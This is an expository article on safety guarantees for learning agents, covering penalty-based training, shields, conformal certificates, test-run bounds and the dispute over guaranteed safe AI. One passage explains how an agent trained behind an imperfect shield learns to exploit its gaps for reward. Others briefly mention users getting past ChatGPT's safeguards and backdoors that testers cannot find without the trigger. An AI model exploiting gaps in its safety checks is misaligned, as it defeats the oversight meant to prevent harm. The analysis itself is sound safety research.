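All four policies meet the limit on average, but each exceeds it in about an eighth to three eighths of its episodes. The proofs for ADRC concern expected cost, and Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim "almost-sure episode-level safety".

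In an older comparison in *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car trained with TRPO and a multiplier had an average cost of 16.65, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 51 and one in a hundred at least 64. The paper's own method, which aims to limit the cost of every episode, had an average of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero. Training can therefore make high-cost episodes rare without a shield, but an objective that limits only the average cost does not prevent them.

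### Violations during training

An agent that learns from safety penalties has to incur some first. In a task where a simulated car presses buttons, Zhang and colleagues found that 90 per cent of training episodes exceeded the safety limit with PPO and the basic multiplier update. PID reduced this to 85 per cent and ADRC to 50 per cent. In an easier task with a four-legged robot, all three stayed below 1 per cent. These violations are harmless in a simulator but could rule out training on a real machine.

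Part of the problem is that the multiplier reacts late. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, so it is highest when the pressure should ease. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost can rise above the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings by also adjusting the multiplier for how far the cost currently is from the limit and how fast it is changing. ADRC adds a running estimate of other influences on the cost and starts with a looser limit that it gradually tightens.

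*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that its method met the cost limits on every task in its tests, while existing methods that reuse old data often oscillated. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with one for each state, so that safe behaviour in one state does not offset danger in another. Such improvements make violations less frequent, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Lagrangian methods, although often effective in practice, "cannot provably guarantee safety at any time".

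### Rare accidents and unfamiliar conditions

A limit on average cost treats many small violations and one severe one alike. If each episode has 1,000 steps, a policy could spend one episode in 40 entirely inside a forbidden zone, commit no violations in the other 39 and still meet a limit of 25. Designers can give severe accidents a higher cost, but the agent learns from this only if such accidents occur in training. Spoor and colleagues trained each policy for 35 million steps, or 35,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. An accident that happens once in 100,000 episodes has a 70 per cent chance of never occurring in that training. Its measured cost is then zero, so neither the policy nor the multiplier adjusts to the danger.

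The training environment also determines what the agent learns to avoid. Suppose the hot-water tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second during training. The agent can learn to open the valve at 95 litres, because three seconds of inflow raise the level to at most 99.5. In a building with higher water pressure, where 2 litres flow in each second, opening the valve at 95 litres can let the level reach 101 and flood the floor. A shield computed for at most 1.5 litres a second would allow the same overflow, but its designers would have had to state that limit explicitly.

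### How many clean runs a claim needs

Since the theorem does not cover the trained network's behaviour in single episodes, the evidence for its safety has to come from testing. Suppose a test team runs a finished policy $n$ times and sees no failure. If the true probability of a failure is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

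$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. A hundred runs without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3 per cent, and a thousand support 0.3 per cent. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, the team needs about three million runs without a failure. At one minute each, these would take a single robot 5.7 years. If one run fails, the team needs about 4.7 million runs in total for the same claim.

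To pass the test reliably, the policy also has to be considerably safer than claimed. A policy that fails on average once in a million runs has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million without a failure, compared with 74 per cent for one that fails once in ten million.

Simulation makes that many runs practical, but the bound then applies to the simulator. Any claim about the real system depends on how well the simulator represents it, so the argument still relies on a model. The test also has to recognise every failure that matters. If it checks only for overflow, three million clean runs would not reveal that the tank was kept at 40 °C.

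The bound applies only to the policy that the team tested, so a retrained policy needs new evidence. A team that releases a new version every month needs three million new runs each month to make the same claim. Limiting the size of each update does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues bound how much one small training update can change the expected cost. With their update limit of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is 40 times the largest cost that any episode can have, so it does not exclude any possible change.

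Testing many versions and keeping one that passes can also mislead teams. If they test 20 policies that each fail once in a million runs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one completes three million runs without failing. Statistical methods can support stronger claims than counting clean runs, or the same claims with fewer runs, but they also need assumptions about the data and the policy.

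### What agents can learn without a model

Training with penalties requires only a penalty signal, not a list of possible transitions, a disturbance bound or a formula. People can supply this signal even for things they cannot define. For example, passengers in a self-driving car could press a button whenever its driving frightens them, and each press could count as a penalty. Nobody would have to write a labelling function for frightening driving, although the button presses are a proxy for it.

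The approach can also work well in practice. In another of Könighofer and colleagues' drone tests, a second drone tried to collide with the first. The unshielded agent collided many times during training but eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent. Könighofer and colleagues also note that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task, so a restrictive shield may slow its learning.

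A penalty can also cover hazards that a shield's model omits, such as the circulation pump in the earlier tank example. An agent that trains on the real tank loses reward for every flood the pump causes, so it can learn not to run the pump when the level is high. It might also apply this lesson to a second pump it has never used. An agent trained in a simulator without a pump would have no reason to learn this about either pump.

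## Statistical certificates for policies and shields

Designers can bound how often a policy fails by counting its failure-free runs. If a filter relies on learned predictions, they also need to know how wrong those predictions can be to choose a safety margin. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives this margin from measured errors. It works for any prediction model, even a poor one, but requires an assumption about the data.

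### From measured errors to a safety margin

Suppose a neural network predicts how high the water in the hot-water tank will rise over the next three seconds. The designers test it on 99 occasions not used in its training and record how many litres the real level exceeded the prediction by each time. These numbers are the calibration scores. To get a margin that the next error has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, the designers take the 95th smallest score. If that is 1.2 litres, the filter adds 1.2 litres to every prediction.

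The next error will bring the number of scores to 100. If all 100 arise in the same way, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, and it exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest. In general, with $n$ scores and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the margin $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, and the next score $s_{n+1}$ satisfies

$$\Pr(s_{n+1} \leq \hat q) \;\geq\; 1-\alpha.$$

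*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves this for independent draws from one distribution and notes that a weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. Scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a known distribution such as a bell curve. A bad network only produces larger scores and therefore a wider margin.

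The 5 per cent is an average over draws of the calibration scores as well as the next occasion. Designers usually calibrate once and then use the same margin thousands of times, so they may be unlucky with their one set of scores. Let $V$ be the true miss rate of the margin they end up with, and let $r$ be the number of calibration scores above it. For independent scores from a continuous distribution, Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, gives the exact law

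$$\Pr(V \leq \epsilon) \;=\; 1-\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

In the tank example, four scores lie above the margin. The true miss rate is above 5 per cent for about 44 per cent of possible calibration sets, and above 10 per cent for about 2.5 per cent of them. If the designers set the margin at the second-largest score instead, they can be 96 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent.

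### Certifying whole runs

Successive states in a run resemble each other, so they are not an exchangeable sample. Whole runs are, if their starting states are independent draws from one distribution. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use this to certify a controller together with its filter. They start $N$ runs from the distribution expected in deployment and count the $k$ runs in which the system fails at any moment. Their theorem assigns the probability that a new run is safe the distribution

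$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\;k+1).$$

A finished controller has one fixed probability of staying safe, so this distribution is best read as a way to calculate confidence bounds. Its 5 per cent quantile is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. With 1,000 runs and no failures, the quantile is $0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.997$, which matches the bound for runs without failures. With five failures, it is about 0.99.

The filter in their experiment uses a neural approximation of the Hamilton-Jacobi value function. It hands control to a learned safe policy when the predicted value of the next state, minus a conformal margin, is zero or less. They calibrated the margin on 10,000 states, each from a different simulated run. The task was to overtake a car while another car approached from the opposite direction. A controller that ignored the other cars failed in 46 per cent of 50 runs. Five filters, differing only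 in their networks' random starting weights, failed in between 2 and 22 per cent. An ensemble of the five failed in 4 per cent. It intervened only when all five filters rejected the next state, and then followed the filter with the highest calibrated value.

The ensemble therefore performed well despite its worst member. But two failures in 50 runs show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is safe in at least about 88 per cent of runs. The best single filter failed once, so the test can't establish whether it or the ensemble is safer.

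Hu used far more runs to certify the filter that infers whether a person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Of 20,000 runs, 438 (2.19 per cent) were unsafe, which certifies a safety probability of at least 97.34 per cent with 99.999 per cent confidence. Restricting the filter to encounters where a classifier predicts that the inference will work raised that bound to 99.21 per cent. Without the classifier, making the filter considerably stricter raised it only to 98.7 per cent.

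Both certificates cover one fixed opponent, trained with a learning algorithm to cause failures. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures than this one. That is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it, and a different aggressive opponent might find other weaknesses.

### Setting the threshold of a filter

Designers can also calibrate a filter's decision directly. Suppose a classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold $\tau$. For the filter to accept at most a fraction $\delta$ of dangerous actions, the designers collect $n$ dangerous actions and set $\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest of their scores, with $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$. A new dangerous action then scores below $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$.

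Since $k$ must be at least 1, the method needs

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\delta}-1$$

recorded hazards. A miss rate of 2 per cent takes at least 49, one of 0.1 per cent takes 999, and one in a million takes 999,999. Ordinary safe operation adds nothing to this count, however long it lasts. In a simulator, hazards cost only computing time. On a real machine, each one is a crash or a situation that would have led to one, unless the designers can label it without letting it happen.

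Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters this way. They recorded random actions and found hazards in 598 of the calibration episodes. They used one hazard from each episode, because hazards within an episode are related. For $\delta = 0.02$, the threshold was the 11th smallest score. With 598 hazards, the lowest miss rate they could have certified was $1/599$, about 0.17 per cent.

The guarantee on missed hazards is the same for a good classifier and a poor one, but the poor one rejects more safe actions. At $\delta = 0.002$, the filter rejected 28 per cent of safe actions with its own safety encoder and 67 per cent with the planner's encoding. At $\delta = 0.2$, it rejected about 4 per cent with either.

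They then ran the planner with these filters at $\delta = 0.02$ in 150 episodes with random starts, goals and block positions. The second and third columns give the share of all episodes that ended in a contact. The last column covers only the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable.

| Filter | Hit a wall | Hit the block | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 11% | 72% |
| Uses the planner's encoding | 1% | 3% | 39% |
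| Uses a separate safety encoder | 6% | 1% | 72% |

The certificate applies to single hazardous actions, whose risks add up over an episode, so it does not bound any of these percentages. It was also calibrated on random actions, which differ from the planner's proposals, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to the planner's proposals for future work.

### Adjusting the threshold during a run

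A fixed threshold can become wrong when conditions change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust it at every step. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, predicts a lower limit for the safety value of an action and computes an updated value once the next state is known. If the updated value is below the limit, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ then changes according to

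$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. An error lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the margin and makes the filter intervene earlier.

After $m$ steps, the margin becomes infinite if $\alpha_t$ is below $1/(m+1)$. The filter then switches to the learned safe policy, and by definition it can't make an error in that step. So $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\lambda$, and adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

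$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t \;\leq\; \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

This argument holds for any sequence of events, including one that an adversary chooses, so it doesn't need exchangeability. But it controls only the long-run average. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the error rate is at most 20.5 per cent after 1,000 steps and 45 per cent after 20. After a few dozen steps, five errors in a row are possible when $\alpha_t$ is 0.2, since each lowers it by only 0.04. Because $\alpha_t$ falls only after an error, the adjustment can't prevent a collision that is itself the first error.

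The errors also concern the learned safety value, which may not match the real danger. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee" and don't claim that the policy the filter switches to is safe.

They tested the method on a simulated car that steered from images around two obstacles, with 16 runs per condition. Under the training conditions, a filter with a fixed threshold averaged 1.2 unsafe steps per run, and the adaptive filter had none. With random disturbances to the steering, the averages were 4.8 and 1.7. In a harder task from Safety-Gymnasium, they ran each filter 25 times for 1,000 steps. The unfiltered car averaged 287.2 unsafe steps, the fixed threshold 140.1, and the adaptive filter 19.9 with $\alpha = 0.1$. "Unsafe" here means a low learned safety value, so these figures don't count collisions. The filters also reduced the average number of goals the car reached,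 from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the adaptive one.

### When calibration data misrepresent deployment

Suppose 10 per cent of the tank's calibration data come from times of high water pressure, and the margin is too small in 41 per cent of those cases and 1 per cent of the others. The overall miss rate is $0.1 \times 41 + 0.9 \times 1 = 5$ per cent, as intended. In a building where the pressure is high half the time, the same margin has a miss rate of 21 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem, where the miss rate exceeds the certified rate because deployment contains a larger share of difficult cases than the calibration data did.

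If the designers know how the mixture has changed, they can weight the scores accordingly. Here each high-pressure score would count five times as much, and each of the others about 0.56 times as much. Weighting doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the data.

The average also hides a problem in the original building, where the tank's margin fails in 5 per cent of cases over the year, as certified, but in 41 per cent of cases when the pressure is high. The maze filter that could not detect the block likewise met its target for all hazards together but not for those the block caused. Designers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups in advance and have enough data from each.

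*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future sample with the stated probability but need not be close to the full set of reachable states. The set can leave out a dangerous region that random runs rarely enter but an optimising agent enters often.

Choosing among plans has a similar effect. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates a planner's predictions with one score per trajectory, the largest error at any point, so that a single margin covers the whole planning horizon. The guarantee does not hold for all the candidate plans at once. If a planner compares 300 candidates and each prediction has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong by more than the margin, about 15 predictions will be wrong by that much. The planner may well choose one of those 15 plans when it takes the most promising candidate.

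The filter also affects which states appear in the data. In the overtaking experiment, Tabbara and colleagues expected a more cautious threshold to reduce violations, but the violation rates did not fall steadily. The filter with the widest margin had the highest rate, at 22 per cent. They attribute the uneven results partly to the small number of runs and partly to a change in the states the safe policy had to handle. During training, the safe policy took over only when the car was close to danger, whereas a cautious filter calls on it much earlier, in situations it hasn't learned to handle. Certifying whole runs avoids this mismatch because the test uses the finished filter, provided that neither the filter nor the policy changes afterwards.

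Designers can also correct for a change of policy in advance, because they know how the new policy chooses its actions. Suppose the old policy opened the valve above 90 litres in ten of 1,000 recorded decisions, and the new one would do so twenty times as often. Each of those ten records then counts twenty times in an estimate of the new policy's risk. Algorithms for high-confidence policy improvement, such as those of Thomas and colleagues in 2019, choose a new policy using one part of the data and test it on another. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns none.

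In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead calibrate how far the new policy may depart from a safe one by limiting the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to any action. The search starts from the safe policy and raises this limit only as long as the adjusted risk estimate stays within the tolerance. The resulting policy can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, for which there would be no data. The guarantee again covers average risk and requires that the environment itself doesn't change. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including biological molecule design, where a moderate risk limit even improved the results because the agent wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

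### Proving safety under an estimated bound

A certificate can supply a number that a proof needs. Suppose the designers of the tank don't know the highest inflow. They record the largest inflow in any second of each of 9,999 valve openings and find a maximum of 2.3 litres a second. They then compute the shield for this value instead of 2, which lowers the highest level at which the valve may open from 93 to 92 litres. As long as the inflow stays within 2.3 litres a second and the other premises hold, the proof guarantees that the tank won't overflow, whatever the agent does.

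The bound can still fail in two ways. By Calafiore's formula, there is a 0.7 per cent chance that the measurements were misleading and that more than 0.05 per cent of all openings exceed the maximum. Otherwise, the chance of an excess during the next 20 openings is at most $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ per cent, so the total risk is at most 1.7 per cent. This assumes that the agent's openings resemble the measured ones. If the agent keeps the valve open for longer, the inflow has more time to exceed the limit.

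Calafiore shows that when a proof relies on several estimated bounds, one can add their violation probabilities and, separately, the chances that the calibration was misleading. This holds however the errors depend on each other. For example, bounds on inflow, gauge error and delay, each with a violation probability of 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, together give 3 per cent at 97 per cent confidence.

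*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies this reasoning to a learned model of the environment. Conformal prediction provides an error set for each step, and a robust controller keeps the system inside a computed region for every error in those sets. For a total risk of 1 per cent over 20 steps, each step may have a risk of only 0.05 per cent, which requires at least 1,999 calibration scores. With one score per whole trajectory, as in *JEPA-Shield*, 99 trajectories could be enough.

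Estimating the bound during operation is harder. Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, control a seven-joint robot arm using a barrier function that needs a bound on how fast the disturbance can change. If the bound is known, the guarantee is deterministic. Otherwise they estimate it from a sliding window of recent measurements, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Each estimate covers a single time step. The controller runs 1,000 times a second, so a miss rate of 1 per cent would mean about ten misses every second. Exchangeability within the window is also doubtful when someone bumps into the arm, because the window then contains only measurements from before the bump.

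*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) also updates a disturbance bound online for a robust controller, and must also assume something about how fast the disturbance changes. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) tests the margin during operation with e-values, which work like the bets of a runtime monitor. These tests don't need independent data or a separate calibration set.

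In these combinations, a small risk at each step usually adds up to a large one over a long enough run. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) says its controller stays safe with "high, though diminishing, probability" as it keeps replanning. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) likewise certifies a deployment of limited length. To extend its guarantee indefinitely, designers would have to add a deterministic robust backup controller. The proof for that controller needs a disturbance bound that always holds, which a finite sample can't establish without further assumptions.

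## What a guarantee buys

The designers of the hot-water tank may have a proof for the shield, a certificate for the highest inflow and a list of hazards. The building's owner wants a single figure for how likely the tank is to flood a flat or hurt someone, and the proof supplies only part of what is needed to estimate this.

Let $H$ be the event that a run causes harm, $V$ the event that it violates the specification, and $A$ the event that all the proof's assumptions hold throughout the run. A harmful run either satisfies the specification or violates it. If it violates it, the assumptions either held or at least one of them failed. Adding up the cases gives

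$$P(H) \;\leq\; P(V \cap A) \;+\; P(\neg A) \;+\; P(H \cap \neg V).$$

The theorem makes the first term zero, or at most $p$ for a probabilistic shield with a limit $p$ on the whole run. If that shield learned its probabilities from samples, the chance that the samples were misleading belongs in the second term. The proof does not bound the second and third terms, so the designers need other evidence for those.

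### One tank for one year

Suppose the designers arrive at the following figures for one tank over one year. All of them are invented.

| Term | What could happen | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Violation while the assumptions hold | Nothing, by the theorem | 0 |
| An assumption fails | The valve leaks, or there is an inlet that nobody drew on the plan | 0.2% |
| An assumption fails | More than 2 litres flow in during one second | 0.5% |
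| An assumption fails | The gauge sticks or the computer runs late | 0.3% |
| Harm although the specification holds | The water is cool enough for bacteria or hot enough to scald | 0.4% |
| Upper bound on harm | | 1.4% |

If an unshielded agent would break the rules in 3 per cent of years even when every assumption holds, the same sum without the shield is 4.4 per cent. The shield removes 3 percentage points, and improving the proof cannot remove any of the other 1.4. With a probabilistic shield, reducing $p$ from 1 to 0.1 per cent would lower the total from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent, but reducing it further to 0.01 per cent would lower the total only to 1.41 per cent.

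After that, the money is better spent on plumbing, such as a pressure regulator, which might cut the risk of excess inflow from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent. A temperature rule would move some of the harm in the third term into the first, where the theorem eliminates it. But the rule also requires new assumptions, such as a working thermometer and a strong enough heater, and the risk that these are false adds to the second term.

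The bound is pessimistic because it counts every failed assumption as a flood. Excess inflow does no harm when the tank is half empty. If only one in five years with excess inflow ended in a flood, the bound would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. But the one-in-five figure depends on how often the agent fills the tank close to the limit, so the designers would have to measure it again for every new agent.

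Small risks per step also add up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a policy proven safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The tank takes a step every second, or about 31.5 million a year. An $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion allows a 3.1 per cent risk per year, and the 0.5 per cent in the table corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 6 billion.

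To support that 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence from records alone, the designers would need about 600 tank-years without an excess. Testing the agent itself might take as long, but records of water pressure can come from buildings that have never had a learning agent, and they remain useful when the agent changes. A regulator with a known maximum flow could make most of these records unnecessary.

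Some of the figures measure uncertainty about a fact, such as whether a building has an inlet missing from the plan, rather than how often something happens. If 1,000 buildings share the plan, a 0.2 per cent chance of this error means a 1 in 500 chance that all of them have the extra inlet, not that about two of them will.

### What each kind of claim covers

The table compares a shield's proof with a certificate based on whole test runs and with the assurance from penalty training.

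| | Shield with a proof | Statistical certificate | Penalty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Any policy behind the shield | The policy tested, with its filter | In theory, the best policy within the cost limit; for a trained network, only what tests show |
| Environments | All that the abstraction allows | The mixture of conditions that the test runs came from | The training environment |
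| Runs | Every run, or all but a share $p$ | All but a stated share, at a stated confidence | The average over runs |
| What voids it | A missing transition, an exceeded bound, a false or late reading | A change in the conditions, the policy or the filter | Incomplete training or a change in the conditions |
| After retraining | Still valid if the shield stays in place | Needs new test runs | Needs new measurements |

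A harm that nobody put into the specification, the definition of a failed run or the cost signal escapes all three.

Most of the shield's value comes from the property in the first row of the table. A team that updates its agent every month can keep the same proof, while a certificate for one policy no longer applies after an update. The agent can also keep learning with the shield in place. According to Könighofer and colleagues, algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's corrections stay the same over time.

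Retraining can still raise the overall risk, because only the first term is the same for every policy. If the abstraction omits a circulation pump, an agent that never runs the pump never breaks the assumption, but after retraining, the agent may run the pump every night, which could break the assumption.

Certificates have an advantage where nobody can write a model, but they depend on conditions staying the same. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The test supports that claim at only 63 per cent confidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of passing. They add that the conclusion may stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A shield that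 assumes a bound on other drivers' behaviour is also vulnerable to such changes, but the bound is written down, so a monitor can compare it with the traffic.

### A complex system with a simple backup

A shielded agent resembles an older arrangement in which a simple safety system backs up a complex one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement allowed it to fail in at most one of 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

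*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how reliable such a pair is. Both systems may fail in the same difficult situations, so multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies could fail together far more often than once in a million.

For the simple system, they instead use the probability $p_B$ that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency it would fail to handle. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails in a random emergency. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the complex system does. This gives

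$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\leq\; P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect})\; p_B \;=\; p_A\,p_B.$$

Here $A$ is the complex system and $B$ is the simple backup. The last step requires that whether the complex system fails in a given emergency be independent of whether the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this holds because imperfection is a permanent property of the backup, not an event in a particular emergency. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 emergencies and the backup has a 5 per cent chance of being imperfect, the pair fails with a probability of at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 20,000.

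A formal proof does not reduce $p_B$ to zero, since the specification behind it may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They also add a probability $C$ for causes that defeat both systems at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\leq\; C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

In their example, $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $p_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ is $10^{-2}$. The total is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, half of it from common causes. An agent and a shield that read the same gauge share such a cause.

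Littlewood and Rushby do not consider a complex system that learns, but learning can break the independence their derivation relies on. Here, each run of the agent counts as an emergency, and an unsafe proposal counts as a failure of the complex system. A perfect shield blocks every unsafe proposal, so the agent gains nothing from making them. If the shield has a gap, some unsafe proposals get through, and where these earn more reward than safe behaviour, the agent learns to make them. How often the complex system fails then depends on whether the shield, which is the backup, has a flaw.

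Suppose training behind an imperfect shield raises the share of runs with an unsafe proposal in the gap from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent. The bound is then $0.2 \times 0.05 = 1$ per cent, 200 times the earlier bound. If the agent made such a proposal in every run, the bound would be 5 per cent, the full probability that the shield is imperfect.

Frequent exploitation also makes a gap easier to find. If any gap would lead to harm in 20 per cent of runs, 20 harmless test runs would reduce the probability that the shield has one from 5 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. This assumes that the testers would recognise the harm and that they test in conditions where the gap matters. For example, runs at normal water pressure would not detect a gap that opens only at high pressure.

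Designers could also train the agent with penalties in a simulator and add the shield only afterwards, so that the agent can't learn where the shield is weak. This would restore much of the independence. It would not help if the designers overlooked the same hazard in both the penalty and the specification, which is another way for the agent and the shield to fail together.

A backup can also do harm by intervening. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did not fail, since it did what its requirements specified. In the three-term bound, this case belongs to the term for harm that occurs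 even though the specification holds.

### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending such guarantees to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the tank, a very small example, the abstraction is the world model, the four rules are the specification, and the algorithm that solves the game is the verifier.

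Advocates of formal guarantees argue largely from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant in a model a backdoor that testers have practically no chance of finding unless they know the trigger.

The framework grades world models from level 0, with no model at all, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. It grades specifications from level 0 to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. The tank's specification is at level 3, a hand-written rule set for a few properties that are easy to formalise. Its abstraction is closest to level 3 on the world-model scale, where human experts have checked the model but nobody has derived it from the laws of physics.

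Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His best example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk, so eliminating every software fault would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. He says that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating whole bodies over years.

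Dickson takes the proponents to be promising zero failure rates. Martinez Suñe replies that the framework does not rely on this, and the paper's definition includes bounds on the probability of harm. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "guarantee". A proof can make one of the three terms zero, as the proponents say, but Dickson is right that the sum of all three is never zero for a physical system.

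Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being precise. She argues that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a body, because it would be enough to check whether any protein of the virus could get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a loose abstraction makes a shield too strict. It makes the problem much smaller, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already named another, inserting a sequence directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

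In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler rule for machines that make DNA. The machines would produce only sequences from a list that a biosafety board has approved. A program can check this rule exactly and without a model of human biology, although the board still has to judge what is safe. Dickson's objection also applies here, since he argues that nobody can easily confirm that a particular machine is the one described in the proof. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections.

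Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a planner needs a model that is accurate along the path it intends to take, while a proof needs one that omits no dangerous response to any action the system might take. Their stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

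Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods, and Ammann replies that short periods can be enough. If a trusted backup controller is ready to take over, the verifier only has to show that the system will still be recoverable a couple of steps ahead. That works for a tank or a grid, where there is usually something safe to fall back on, but not for irreversible actions such as publishing dangerous information.

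Zac Hatfield-Dodds's criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is partly about priorities. He welcomes AI tools that produce formally verified software but does not think they are a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann thinks that verified software could protect critical infrastructure from attacks by people or AI systems, and that progress in AI will make it much cheaper to produce. AI provers' success rate on one benchmark of formal mathematics rose from 26 to 63 per cent in the year before her post.

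Better provers don't address Dickson's main point, however. He accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects the hardest work to be writing models and specifications. Evidence from 2026 on how well AI writes specifications is mixed, since leading language models translate short commands into formulas far more reliably than they translate complex sentences. A prover can't correct a mistranslation because it takes the formula as given.

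One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that the British research agency ARIA and others were funding projects to test the idea. The first commenter also said that planning for runtime monitoring was an excellent idea but inconsistent with the programme's claims, since monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The three-term bound answers this objection, because the proof covers the first term and a monitor helps with the second.

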